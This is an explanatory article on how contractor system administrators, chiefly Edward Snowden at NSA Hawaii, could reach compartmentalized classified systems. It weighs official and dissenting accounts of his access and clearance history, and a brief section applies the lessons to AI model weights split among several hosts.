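# Contractor system administrators who bridged compartmentalized intelligence systems

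## Clearances, compartments and administrator access

The United States government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in compartments. A compartment is a body of classified information open only to people who hold a general security clearance and whom an agency has also approved by name for that compartment. This limits the damage a disloyal or careless person can do, because she can give away little beyond the contents of her own compartments. But agencies store compartments on computers run by system administrators, who install software, repair faults and control which accounts can open which files. One administrator may look after machines that serve many compartments. Many administrators are contractors, whom a private company employs and assigns to an agency. Over a career, they may work for several companies and at several agencies.

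A bridging person can reach two or more systems that their owners mean to keep separate, at once or one after another. The best known is Edward Snowden, who worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and took many of its documents in 2012 and 2013. Harold Martin, also a contractor, kept papers from four government bodies in his house and car. In 2025, two engineers at the software contractor Opexus could reach the data of many agencies through their one employer. The same could happen with AI models if developers divide a model among several hosting companies and a small group of engineers serves more than one of them.

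### Levels, compartments and need to know

American classification has three levels, defined by the harm that disclosure would do. The District of Maryland grand jury's indictment in *United States of America v. Harold T. Martin III* (2017) gives the standard definitions. Information is confidential if officials could reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, secret if they could expect serious damage, and top secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies it must be able to identify and describe that damage. The agency that owns a piece of information chooses its level, so agencies may treat similar material differently, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Security Clearance Process* (2023).

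Compartments restrict access separately from classification levels. The main family is Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which covers intelligence sources, methods and processes. An analyst with a top secret clearance and approval for a compartment on satellite collection may not open a file from a compartment on human informants, even though her clearance covers the file's level. She can tell the two kinds of file apart by their headers and footers, which list each document's highest classification level and its compartments. Each paragraph also has its own marking.

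Need to know is the rule that a cleared person may see only what the job requires. A clearance is a finding that someone is eligible for access, but it does not grant access by itself. According to the Grand Jury for the District of Maryland, a person could have access to classified information only if an official had found them eligible, they had signed a non-disclosure agreement and received a clearance, and they needed to know the information. Members of Congress need no clearance because of the office they hold, but the Congressional Research Service reported that the need-to-know rule still applies to them.

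Need to know is much harder for software to enforce than the other conditions. A clearance or a compartment approval is a database entry that software can check, but whether someone needs a given file for this week's task is a judgment. Software can only approximate that judgment with lists of the accounts that may open each folder, and somebody has to write and correct those lists.

### Why an administrator is an exception

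Suppose one file server holds the work of two compartments, A and B. When an analyst in A tries to open a file, the operating system checks her account against a list of permissions, which lets her open files in A but not in B. The server's administrator can edit that list to give her own account access to B, or reset the password of someone who already has access. She can also read B's files from the nightly backup, which copies everything on the server. On many systems, she can alter the log that records her actions.

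System administrators can usually read the files on the machines they run because their job requires control of those machines, not because the server is defective. They must be able to change permissions to repair a fault in them, and to reach the backup copy to restore a lost file. An agency can satisfy the rules on clearance by clearing its administrators for every compartment on their machines, but this does not give them a need to know what the files contain.

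Such rights are generally called privileged access. In an August 2016 audit of NSA, the Department of Defense Inspector General followed a January 2016 NSA policy in defining it as a higher level of access than "normal processes and system operations" require. The auditors explained that system administrators have this access to maintain, configure and operate computer systems. It also lets them read the files, although that is not one of the listed purposes.

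An agency can separate the power to run a system from the power to read the data on it. If it encrypts the files and gives the keys to somebody else, an administrator can move, copy and back up data that she cannot read. This works well for stored data but less well for files that people search and edit all day, because ordinary software must decrypt a file to use it, and whoever controls the machine at that moment can generally get at the contents. An agency can also require a second person for the most dangerous operations, though this takes more staff and slows the work.

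NSA has an authority, separate from the authority to read files, for moving data on or off an information system with removable media, such as a USB drive. An authorizing officer approves a person to do this, and that person is called a data transfer agent. The definitions do not prohibit one person from being both an administrator and a data transfer agent.

Access rights also tend to accumulate. An engineer joins a project, receives the rights it requires, then moves to another project and receives more. Unless somebody removes the first set, she now has both. Security managers call this privilege creep. The official reports on the cases of Snowden, Martin and Opexus seldom use the term, and it may not always apply to them. The Department of Defense Inspector General found, for example, that after June 2013 NSA took privileged access away from users whose duties did not require it. Those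 users may have accumulated the excess access over several jobs, which would be privilege creep, but a manager may instead have given them too much on the first day.

A contractor can bridge compartmentalized systems without accumulating access rights. Even if each agency closes his account on the day he leaves, he may still keep copies of material from every place he has worked.

### How contractors enter

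An agency that wants outside help signs a contract with a company, called the prime contractor. The prime contractor often gives part of the work to other companies, called subcontractors, which may hire subcontractors of their own. An engineer at the bottom of this chain can work inside the agency, use its computers and take daily instructions from its staff, while a company the agency did not choose pays her salary.

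For classified work, both the company and the engineer need clearance. The company's clearance, called a facility clearance, usually comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon. Once DCSA finds the company eligible, it enters the National Industrial Security Program, the common set of rules that replaced separate agency programs after 1993. The company must then run its own security program, including one to detect insider threats. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, states that DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and handles an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts.

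Some of those facilities hold no classified material. DCSA calls them "non-possessing", and their cleared employees do classified work elsewhere, for instance at the agency they serve. A company that employs an administrator this way has the personnel file and the duty to watch for insider threats, but the machines and the logs of what the administrator does on them are in another organization's building.

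The engineer cannot apply for a clearance on her own. As the Congressional Research Service described the process, her employer first decides that her position requires access to classified information and tells its customer agency. If the agency agrees, it sponsors her. She fills in a long questionnaire about her life, investigators check it, and a federal employee weighs the result against thirteen guidelines, covering matters such as debts, drug use, foreign ties and past handling of protected information. Government employees go through the same procedure. Particular compartments have further requirements. After that, the company can assign her to the agency, where somebody creates her accounts and, if she is an administrator, gives her privileged access.

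The agency usually pays for the investigation, and in 2023 DCSA charged $5,410 for the standard version of the more thorough kind. Investigations have become faster. The Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of reforming the process, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 that investigations for high-risk positions, which include those with top secret clearances, took an average of 60 days, down from 157. These averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases. Two months is still a long time for a company with a contract to fill, so someone who already has a clearance is valuable to it. Agencies generally accept each other's clearance decisions, a practice called reciprocity, so such a person can move between them without starting again.

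Agencies that are supposed to be separate often share a pool of contractors, who may come from one firm or several. Under the clearance rules, this is not a problem. The rules are meant to establish whether a person is trustworthy, and someone whom one agency can trust with its secrets can presumably be trusted by another. Compartments are based on the more pessimistic assumption that some trusted people will turn out not to deserve that trust.

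### How many people hold clearances

The latest official government-wide count that separates out contractors is in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. The report counts everyone the government had found eligible for access to classified information, and then the smaller number "in access", meaning people who had also been briefed into it.

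| On 1 October 2019 | All | Contractors | Contractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, any level | 4,243,937 | 1,030,280 | 24% |
| In access, any level | 2,949,756 | 944,974 | 32% |
| In access, top secret | 1,251,958 | 472,576 | 38% |

The contractors' share rises down the table. About 92 percent of eligible contractors were in access, compared with 59 percent of eligible government employees and military personnel. This is probably because agencies clear contractors for particular jobs, whereas the armed forces clear many people in case they need access at short notice. The one-in-four figure for eligibility therefore understates contractors' role in classified work, especially at the top secret level.

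These are minimum figures for contractors. ODNI listed another 309,033 people with access as "other", mostly because one of its three databases did not record who employed them, and some of them were contractors too. The Congressional Research Service added the contractor and "other" columns, which is why some sources give a total of 1,346,765 contractors for the same date.

Later totals are higher but less detailed. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives a total of about 5.4 million on 1 October 2022, without a separate figure for contractors. Part of the increase comes from including people eligible for sensitive positions as well as those eligible for classified information. GAO also checked 305 statistics on the clearance process at seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found that 191 were inaccurate or incomplete.

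The newest official series, from the Performance Accountability Council, runs to the third quarter of fiscal 2026. It covers only the Pentagon's people and leaves out four intelligence agencies, including NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency whose papers Martin also had. The council publishes the series as a chart without printed values, which ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, read as showing roughly 5.5 million eligible people by early fiscal 2026 and between 2.2 and 2.4 million in access over the preceding years. For contractors, a more recent figure comes from ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Hiring Trends*, which cites official data for the third quarter of fiscal 2023 and puts about one million industry contractors in the Pentagon's count. That is close to the 2019 figure for the whole government, so "about a million" is probably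 still right.

ODNI grouped clearance holders by type of employer and level of clearance. It did not count how many had privileged access or how many served more than one agency, figures that would show how common it is for one person to bridge compartmentalized systems.

### Model weights split among hosts

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. A developer who fears theft can split the weights among several hosts, which are companies or sites that run servers for all or part of someone else's model. The most careful way to do this is secret sharing. For example, the developer could turn the weights into three pieces, called shares, and give one to each of three hosts. With a threshold of two, any two shares are enough to rebuild the weights. A single share looks like random numbers, so a thief who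 steals one learns nothing about the model. If one host is destroyed, the developer can recover the weights from the other two.

Splitting the weights protects them only if the holders of different shares do not combine them and no one person or attacker can reach enough shares to rebuild the secret. This is the non-collusion assumption, and it requires the hosts to be separate in their people as well as in their ownership. Suppose three companies with different shareholders in different cities each hold a share, and any two shares can rebuild the weights. The first and second hosts both buy maintenance from the same contractor, which sends the same cleared engineer to both. With privileged access at each, she can copy the two shares she needs, although the companies have not conspired and may not know that they share an engineer. A threshold of three would stop her unless she also served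 the third host, but losing any one share would then destroy the developer's copy as well.

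## Edward Snowden at NSA Hawaii, 2012 to 2013

Edward Snowden moved to Hawaii at the end of March 2012, aged 28, to work as a system administrator at NSA's regional center there. His employer was the computer company Dell, a subcontractor on NSA's contract for technical support at its field sites. Between the summer of 2012 and May 2013 he copied a very large number of classified documents. He then flew to Hong Kong and gave many of them to journalists, who began publishing on 5 June. By then he had left Dell for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton.

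The fullest official account of how Snowden obtained the NSA documents is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures*. The committee finished it in September 2016 and released it that December, after intelligence officials blacked out many passages. It is hostile to Snowden, and he and several journalists dispute parts of it.

Snowden's access came from four sources: the files his job required him to handle, the personal drives he could open as an administrator, the credentials of co-workers, and his later post as a Booz Allen analyst. A control that blocks access through one of these may not block it through another.

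### The files his job required

Snowden worked in the technical support office. Most of NSA Hawaii's staff had moved to a new building at the start of 2012, but the support workers stayed in the "tunnel", an underground site from the Second World War. According to the House Intelligence Committee, his work included moving large numbers of files between internal servers so that other employees in Hawaii could use them. The servers ran Microsoft SharePoint, a common program for storing and sharing documents.

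Two government officials told NPR in September 2013 that the documents Snowden leaked had all been in a file-sharing area of NSA's intranet, where analysts could read and discuss them (WGCU News, *Officials*, 2013). Anyone with a top secret clearance and approval for SCI could open that area. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the intelligence agencies had often not known what the others knew, and since then they had encouraged this kind of sharing. One of Snowden's tasks was to move especially sensitive documents from the shared area to somewhere more secure.

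Lonny Anderson, who ran NSA's networks, said in an interview that Snowden's clearance gave him access to "the lion's share" of what he took. According to Anderson, Snowden used his administrator rights to read only a small part of it, but he needed them to get documents off the network, which an ordinary user could not have done. *Foreign Policy* reported the interview, and SBS's *Comment* republished the report.

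Anderson had some reason to prefer this explanation, since it meant that a policy of sharing was more at fault than the networks he managed. But it also meant that thousands of other people could have read the same documents. When White House officials asked him in June 2013 whether there was another Snowden, he said he did not know. Contrary to the usual picture of the danger, Snowden seldom had to change permissions to get into a closed folder, because most of the folders he wanted were open.

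Snowden gives a similar account in his 2019 memoir *Permanent Record*. According to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), a critical essay on the weblog Electrospaces, he was the only employee of NSA Hawaii's Office of Information Sharing. He began by reading and saving posts from the internal bulletin boards where NSA sites shared news. Then his boss approved a program that Snowden called Heartbeat. It constantly checked several agencies' networks for new documents and copied them in full, so that Hawaii would still have them if its cable to headquarters failed. Snowden wrote that nearly all the documents he later gave to journalists came through Heartbeat.

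If that is right, it complicates the committee's conclusion that Snowden began unauthorized mass downloading on 12 July 2012, about three weeks after a manager rebuked him for an e-mail in a quarrel over a software update. emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a page-by-page critique by the journalist Marcy Wheeler, notes that Snowden has described the downloading of that period as part of transferring documents. The July downloading may therefore have been approved copying that he later misused. Officials blacked out the passages that follow the committee's description of his downloading tools, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee knew about Heartbeat.

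### Two networks at one desk

The House Intelligence Committee reported that the documents, about 1.5 million by its count, came from two classified networks, NSA's internal NSANet and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), which carries top secret and SCI material for the intelligence agencies. Snowden's downloading tools collected whatever they could reach on NSA's internal networks and on other agencies' classified web pages, regardless of subject. Besides the 1.5 million, he downloaded 374,000 blank documents from an Army intelligence message system, which suggests that he was doing little selection.

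Snowden's access bridged different agencies' systems. Another agency that put a page on JWICS might vet its own administrators carefully and watch its own servers closely, but once somebody could read the page from a desk in Hawaii, its safety also depended on NSA's control of that desk. In the clearest example, the CIA refused in 2010 to let Snowden, by then a contractor for Dell, see its information, yet by his own account Heartbeat was later copying documents from the CIA's network.

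The agencies had created much of the connection between these networks themselves. They set up JWICS so that cleared people in one agency could read what others had written, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that Snowden had to defeat a barrier between it and NSANet. Need to know was the separation that failed. Nobody's job requires reading everything on two networks, but an account that can open one page can usually open all of them, and a program can go through them one after another.

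Snowden also stored everything Heartbeat collected on a server that only he managed, according to Shortform's summary of his memoir. He could then use these copies regardless of who controlled the originals.

### Colleagues' drives

The House Intelligence Committee found that Snowden used his administrator privileges to search NSA employees' personal network drives and copy what interested him, and described this as exceeding the access his job required. Some of the drives belonged to people involved in filling a job he had applied for, and he searched those for files on hiring and promotion. Officials redacted the number of employees whose drives he searched.

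Here, unlike with the shared files, Snowden depended on privileged access. The committee based this finding mainly on NSA documents. According to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*, Snowden does not answer the finding in his memoir, although he writes frankly about how easily he got around NSA's monitoring.

### Co-workers' credentials

The committee also found that Snowden asked several co-workers for their security credentials to reach information he could not access himself. This finding is one of the most disputed parts of the story, and the evidence for it is uneven.

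The best evidence is a February 2014 letter from NSA to Congress, described in MPR News' *NSA* (2014). A civilian NSA employee had told the FBI that he let Snowden use his digital certificate, an electronic key that identifies its holder to the network, to reach classified information on NSANet. According to the letter, Snowden captured the employee's password when the employee typed it in. The employee did not know that Snowden meant to disclose anything. He resigned after NSA revoked his clearance and told him it planned to fire him. A contractor and a member of the military also lost their access to NSA data, for reasons not given in the letter.

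NSA had supposedly denied Snowden access to NSANet before he borrowed the certificate, but his job was to administer machines on NSA's internal networks, so the denial probably applied only to particular parts of NSANet.

Estimates larger than the committee's "several" have less evidence behind them. The committee's word comes from a briefing that NSA gave its staff in July 2013. In November 2013 Reuters reported, from one unidentified source, that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins and passwords by saying he needed them for his work. The following January he called that story "simply wrong" and denied having stolen passwords or tricked "an army of co-workers", according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014).

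The claim that Snowden borrowed one certificate seems well supported, since the employee admitted lending it and lost his job over it. Snowden's denial is consistent with a colleague willingly lending him a certificate, but not with his capturing a password. No court has heard the evidence on either side, and it is unclear how much Snowden gained this way. If Anderson was right that Snowden's clearance alone gave him access to most of what he took, he needed the credentials only for a small and perhaps especially sensitive remainder.

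### Why the copying looked like work

The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not set them off. The House Intelligence Committee explained that his legitimate duties already involved moving large amounts of data between servers. Such alerts compare activity with what is normal for the user. A clerk who usually opens thirty documents a day would probably be noticed if she opened ten thousand, but that number would be normal for someone whose job is to move documents in bulk.

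In a footnote, the committee explained that NSA had authorized Snowden to transfer large quantities of data on its network, but not to gather data so that he could later carry it out on removable media. While the files were still moving between servers, the only difference was his intention, so monitoring network traffic could not reveal which he was doing.

People were no better able than the software to distinguish Snowden's copying from his work. One of the officials who spoke to NPR said, "He was observed [moving documents], but it was his job." In 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held much more than most employees' did and asked him what he was doing. Snowden gave an answer consistent with his duties, and the matter seems to have ended there.

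In a similar episode in his memoir, someone complained about how much storage he was using, and he then decided to share his collection with his colleagues, which gave him a reason to keep adding to it. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that agency officials had briefly challenged him and that he had carried on (excerpted by La Quadrature du Net as *Snowden Used Low-Cost Tool to Best N.S.A*). These may all be the same incident.

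The colleague was right to ask, but had only Snowden's word for the answer. To check it, the colleague would have needed someone else who knew what the task required, and Snowden had no co-workers in his own office. If Snowden's boss really had approved Heartbeat, he might have confirmed the story.

Taking documents out of the building was a separate step. In late August 2012 Snowden asked for a full desktop computer that served mainly as a terminal for a virtual machine on NSA's servers. NSA Hawaii had many of these while it was changing over to simpler terminals, so he needed no special approval. The committee found that the arrangement opened a loophole, which he exploited. It saw no evidence that NSA had known of the loophole, and most of the details remain secret. MPR News reported that James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged to senators in 2014 that the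 Hawaii site had weaker security than NSA's headquarters in Maryland.

### A new job and the old desk

At the end of March 2013, Snowden joined Booz Allen Hamilton as an analyst at NSA's threat operations center in Hawaii, which helped defend military networks against foreign hackers. The job gave him access to more documents, and the House Intelligence Committee found that he later removed many of them. In *Snowden sought Booz Allen job to gather evidence on NSA surveillance*, Lam quoted him as saying he took the job because it let him see lists of machines around the world that NSA had hacked.

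NSA's early public statements may have understated what Snowden could access by then. Anderson said in 2013 that Snowden had taken documents about NSA's programs but had not accessed raw intercepts, meaning the calls and e-mails themselves. In July 2014, *The Washington Post* described about 160,000 intercepted e-mails and instant messages that Snowden had given it.

Snowden's new desk lacked the kind of workstation he had used to remove files, so he went back after hours to his old desk in a different NSA facility, twenty minutes' drive away. His work as an analyst gave him no reason to be in that building. Wheeler, who objects to much else in the committee's report, repeats this point without disputing it.

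In April and May 2013, Snowden could both read this last set of documents and take them out, because he was now an analyst but could still use the equipment from his earlier job as an administrator. The analyst job alone gave him no easy way to remove files, and as an administrator he had not been able to read everything the analysts could.

Snowden could certainly still enter the building and use a workstation there. This looks like privilege creep, but the committee did not disclose whether his old administrator account still worked. He may have logged in at his old desk as an analyst. If so, a review of his computer accounts would have found no leftover privileges, and NSA would have had to reclaim the workstation or cancel his entry to the building to end this access.

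Snowden's change of employer may have made his continued presence at his old site easier to miss. Dell knew that he had left its contract, and Booz Allen knew what he needed for his new job, but the buildings and computers belonged to NSA, so someone there had to notice that the new Booz Allen analyst was the former Dell administrator. He still worked for the same agency on the same island, so people who saw him at the old site probably did not find it strange.

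Privilege creep explains only what Snowden did after he changed jobs. By the committee's dates, he had already been copying documents for more than eight months, and by his own account, a program he ran while at Dell supplied nearly everything he gave to journalists. His access as an administrator was enough for that, without any rights left over from an earlier job. This failure was arguably worse than privilege creep, because removing old rights promptly would not have fixed it.

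### The controls that were missing

The House Intelligence Committee believed that relatively simple changes would have stopped Snowden or drastically cut the number of files he could remove. NSA could have automatically detected the malicious use of downloading tools, physically disabled removable media on the workstations of people who didn't need it for work, and required two people for every transfer of data to removable media.

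The two-person rule is the most convincing of these. Automatic detection would have had the same problem as the traffic alerts, because administrators had the downloading tools for legitimate purposes and Snowden's boss may have approved a program that did something similar. Disabling removable media would have helped only if NSA had decided that Snowden did not need it, and administrators are among the people most likely to have a reason to use it. It is easier for a second person at the point of removal to decide whether files should leave the network at all, and hundreds of thousands of documents from two networks plainly should not.

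Even with two-person control, a busy colleague who trusted Snowden might have approved a modest transfer without looking closely. One colleague had accepted his explanation for his crowded drive, and another, according to NSA, had lent him a certificate. The committee's claim is therefore stronger about the scale of the loss than about whether any loss would have occurred. NSA adopted two-person controls for removable media soon after the disclosures, among other reforms.

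### What the 1.5 million figure means

The House Intelligence Committee stated as fact in its report that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents. In the statement it issued with the declassified version, the committee more accurately called the number an estimate.

Senior officials had earlier been open about the uncertainty. Keith Alexander, who had just retired as NSA's director, said in an interview quoted by The Intercept (2014) that nobody really knew what Snowden had taken. He said the agency could accurately count only the documents Snowden had "touched" or might have downloaded, which came to over a million. The next month Clapper said of Snowden that "a lot of what he looked at, he couldn't pull down", according to *Snowden's impact being reassessed*, a column in the Lawrence Journal-World.

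Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that the government's figure at the time, 1.7 million documents, covered everything he had touched and that he took far fewer. Techdirt's *Snowden Says He Purposely Left Clues For NSA* (2014) quotes him as saying that he tried to leave traces so that investigators could tell which documents he had taken and which he had only touched. He has not given a verifiable number.

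| Group of documents | Number | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Touched or possibly downloaded | More than 1 million | Alexander, 2014 |
| Shared with reporters | 50,000 to 200,000 | Alexander, earlier estimate |
| Removed | About 1.5 million | House Intelligence Committee, 2016 |
| Published or cited by the press by August 2016 | Under 0.1 percent of those removed, so fewer than 1,500 | House Intelligence Committee, 2016 |

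*Snowden leaked 200,000 NSA documents*, published by iTnews, is the source of the estimate of how many documents he gave to reporters. In 2014 The Daily Beast reported that officials thought Snowden had taken about 1.4 million other documents, which they could not locate. Much of the argument about the damage he did concerns those documents.

The committee may have had better evidence than Alexander did. Its report cites an NSA paper from January 2015, written after more forensic work, but officials redacted most of what the report drew from it. It is safest to treat 1.5 million as the government's estimate, perhaps a high one, of how many documents Snowden copied. The exact number matters less for judging how much he could reach, since he could have copied any document he opened. It is more significant that NSA had to estimate, because months after the disclosures it still could not tell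 from its records which documents he had taken out of the building.

### How far to trust the committee

The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or the people who had worked with him. They wanted to avoid disturbing a future prosecution, so they spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues and supervisors. emptywheel points to several claims that reached the committee this way, including one that Snowden had attended a hackers' conference in China, which came from a co-worker who apparently did not like him.

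Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received archives of documents from Snowden, identified plainer errors in the committee's public summary in a September 2016 essay for The Century Foundation. The committee had written that Snowden left Army training because of shin splints and never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma. Gellman had seen Army papers that gave the diagnosis as stress fractures in both shins, and a Maryland test report showing that Snowden scored 3550, with 2250 needed to pass. The full report mentions the diploma records in a footnote, but the committee left the summary unchanged when it published the report.

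Gellman also doubted the committee's claim that Snowden had stolen the answers to an NSA employment test, arguing that a qualified engineer would not have needed them. This argument rests only on plausibility and is weaker than Gellman's documents. In its full report, the committee stated that Snowden found the test and its answers among the files he had already copied, citing a magazine article that quoted NSA's deputy director.

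Members of both parties supported the report, but it was not neutral, because the committee also had a case to argue. On the day it finished the report, its members wrote to the President urging him not to pardon Snowden. Human rights groups were campaigning for a pardon, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

These problems affect the committee's description of Snowden's character more than its account of his access, which it based largely on NSA's technical papers, including one from October 2014 on the methods he used. NSA had an interest in presenting him as having deceived his colleagues, so the findings about credentials deserve more caution. But it had no interest in inventing its own failures, such as alerts that did not sound or a loophole it had overlooked. The committee's account is probably right where it both embarrasses NSA and agrees with Snowden's memoir, as it does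 on the bulk copying and his use of his job as cover.

### Snowden's reasons and the case for the disclosures

Snowden wrote in his memoir that he started searching NSA's files to test a suspicion, formed while working in Japan, that the United States had built a system of mass surveillance. He told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials, none of whom acted. According to VICE News, he also said that whistleblower law did not protect him because he worked for a private company. The committee found no evidence that he had raised such concerns with anyone and argued that a Defense Department regulation protected contractors who did. Gellman replied that *The Washington Post* had examined the claim that whistleblower protections covered Snowden and found it largely incorrect.

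Gellman argues that the disclosures did some harm but much more good. For example, Google, Microsoft and others encrypted the private links between their data centers after he and a colleague reported that the NSA was tapping such links. *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Snowden's documents. Snowden has said that he would return for a trial in which he could argue that he acted in the public interest, but the Espionage Act does not allow that defense, as *The Intercept* explained.

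The committee answered that most of the documents he took concerned military and intelligence programs and had nothing to do with anyone's privacy. It expected the government to eventually spend billions of dollars repairing the damage. The two sides are partly talking about different documents. Gellman defends what journalists chose to publish, a tiny fraction of the total, while the committee objected most strongly to the copying of everything else. The committee also blamed the published stories for serious losses of intelligence.

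## How Snowden's clearance passed between agencies and contractors

NSA gave Snowden access in Hawaii based on a clearance he had first obtained for a job at a reception desk. A University of Maryland language research center sponsored him for a top secret clearance in 2005. The House Intelligence Committee reported that the investigation turned up one adverse comment, from a woman who did not recommend him for access. A counselor then recommended him without reservations, and he passed a polygraph.

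Four months after Snowden started, the defense company BAE Systems hired him as a system administrator on a CIA contract. In August 2006 he became a CIA employee, in an entry-level job maintaining computers and telephone systems.

### The flag that arrived too late

The CIA sent Snowden abroad in March 2007. His supervisor called him energetic and experienced with Microsoft systems, but also immature and unwilling to take advice, and recorded six counseling sessions in seven months. Snowden also altered the fonts in the software for his own performance review. In September 2008 the CIA refused to end his tour early, but he flew home to Washington anyway for medical appointments. His supervisors recommended that he not return.

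Around the time he came back, while still a CIA employee, Snowden applied to Perot Systems, an NSA contractor. Perot sponsored him on 25 March 2009. On 31 March, NSA's security office looked him up in Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' shared database of clearances. The office found a clearance in good standing with nothing against him and approved his access on 7 April.

A flag then appeared on his entry. Officials blacked out what it was and exactly when it appeared, but the committee explained that NSA missed it because the agency had checked the entry three weeks earlier. The flag therefore dates from about 21 April, two weeks after the approval.

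Scattered Castles did not alert NSA to the CIA's concerns about Snowden after NSA had checked his record. Faster data entry would have helped only if the CIA had recorded those concerns by 31 March, when NSA made its check. After that date, NSA needed either an automatic alert or a reason to check again. The committee noted that the alerting function has since been fixed.

But the CIA had doubts about Snowden long before the flag. By December 2008 its files recorded the six counseling sessions and the unauthorized trip. On 31 March, NSA could have learned far more by phoning Snowden's CIA supervisors than it did from the database.

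The committee wrote that it did not know whether NSA would have treated Snowden's hiring any differently if it had received the warning. Schmitt (2013), *C.I.A. Warning on Snowden in '09 Said to Slip Through the Cracks*, in *The New York Times*, made the warning sound more serious, citing unnamed officials who said the CIA had suspected Snowden of trying to break into classified files. The closest match in the readable parts of the committee's report is the font incident, and emptywheel judged from the same report that the complaint did not seem too serious. Time's *Should Snowden Have Been Stopped in 2009?* reported that officials had deemed it a mild complaint about personal behavior, so nobody forwarded it automatically.

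One official quoted by UPI (2013) said that even after a bad report, a person "could still keep his security clearance and move to another job." This general weakness exists however serious the report is. In Snowden's case, the NSA never had the chance to decide whether the complaint was trivial.

### The CIA's refusal in 2010

Dell bought Perot in 2009, and Snowden worked for Dell at NSA sites overseas for just over a year. When he returned to the United States in September 2010, Dell tried to move him to a job supporting the CIA's computer systems. The CIA saw the flag in Scattered Castles and refused him access to its information.

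Dell put Snowden on leave for three months, until it had a job for him that needed no clearance. In December he began technical sales work supporting a CIA contract. In early 2012, after another leave of absence, he took the administrator's job at NSA Hawaii, which required a counterintelligence polygraph. His first test was inconclusive and his second was successful. NSA's security office learned nothing further from the inconclusive result.

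Snowden, a former CIA employee, went back to work for NSA about a year and a half after the CIA turned him away, with the same employer and the same clearance. By then the flag had been in the shared database for almost three years. The committee did not explain publicly why the flag didn't stop him. NSA may not have checked again because it had already approved him once, or someone may have checked and thought the matter minor.

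The contrast shows that the information was serious enough for one agency to act on. It does not prove that NSA would have refused him in 2009 if it had seen the flag, because the CIA had written the underlying complaints and could read them in full, whereas NSA would have seen a marker and had to ask the reason for it.

### The 2011 reinvestigation

NSA had one more chance to learn of the CIA's concerns. People with top secret clearances were then reinvestigated every few years, and Snowden's reinvestigation was due in the fall of 2010, just as the CIA was refusing him. US Investigations Services (USIS), a private company working for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), completed it in May 2011 and found nothing against him.

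After the leaks, the National Counterintelligence Executive, an office responsible for protecting the government against spies, reviewed the investigation and called it incomplete. The House Intelligence Committee listed the main gaps:

- The investigators did not try to verify that Snowden had worked for the CIA, or to speak to his supervisors there.
- Snowden had reported a past security violation of his own, and they did not check his version of it independently.
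- They found no character references beyond the two people he had named, his mother and his girlfriend.

The most damaging omission was the CIA, Snowden's most recent government employer. A conversation with almost any of his supervisors there would have revealed the counseling sessions. The committee concluded that more information in these areas could have alerted NSA to the CIA's concerns.

The government also accused USIS of fraud, in a case people often connect with Snowden. Blake Percival, a former USIS executive, brought the suit as a whistleblower, and the Justice Department joined it. The department alleged that from March 2008 to at least September 2012, USIS marked investigations as complete and gave them to OPM even though some had not been through the quality review its contract required. Employees called this "dumping" or "flushing". According to CBS News' *Snowden background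 check company accused of defrauding gov't*, the government counted at least 665,000 such cases, 40 percent of the company's work in that period. USIS blamed a small group of individuals.

Snowden's investigation falls within those dates, but nobody has shown that it was one of the dumped cases. CBS News reported that it was not part of the lawsuit, and POGO's *DOJ Sues Firm that Screened Edward Snowden and Navy Yard Shooter* (2014) found the complaint unclear on the point. The suit also concerned dumping, which meant skipping the review of an investigator's finished work, whereas Snowden's investigators had left some of the work undone. A reviewer might have noticed that nobody had called the CIA, but a reviewer may also have looked at the file and passed it.

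No court decided whether the allegations were true. USIS and its parent company filed for bankruptcy in February 2015 and settled that August, giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. They paid the government nothing and admitted no guilt (Washington Technology, *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga*, 2015).

The government reacted slowly to the suit. In *OPM IG Statement*, McFarland, OPM's inspector general, wrote that the Justice Department had told his office about it in August 2011. By the government's own account, the dumping then continued for at least another year.

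### Who could see his conduct

In Hawaii, Snowden worked for Dell, a subcontractor to CACI International, which held the contract with NSA. By 2013, people in at least six places had seen him behave in ways that might have interested a security officer.

| Who | What they saw |
|---|---|
| CIA supervisors, 2007 to 2009 | Counseling sessions, unauthorized trip home |
| Co-workers at an overseas NSA site, 2009 to 2010 | An attempt to get information about the war in Iraq that his job did not require |
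| Dell, 2010 to 2012 | The failed move to the CIA, two long periods of leave |
| NSA's contract manager in Washington, June 2012 | An e-mail quarrel with a government manager |
| Supervisors at NSA Hawaii, 2012 to 2013 | Adequate work, frequent arrival in the afternoon |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, May and June 2013 | A claim of epilepsy without medical evidence, then his disappearance |

The table does not include CACI. It neither employed Snowden nor ran the site where he worked, so it probably had the least contact with him.

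Dell was in the best position to connect Snowden's history at the CIA with his work at NSA, because it knew it had been unable to place him at the CIA and it later placed him at NSA. But the CIA may not have told Dell its reasons, and a company paid to fill posts has little incentive to raise doubts about an employee whose clearance is still valid.

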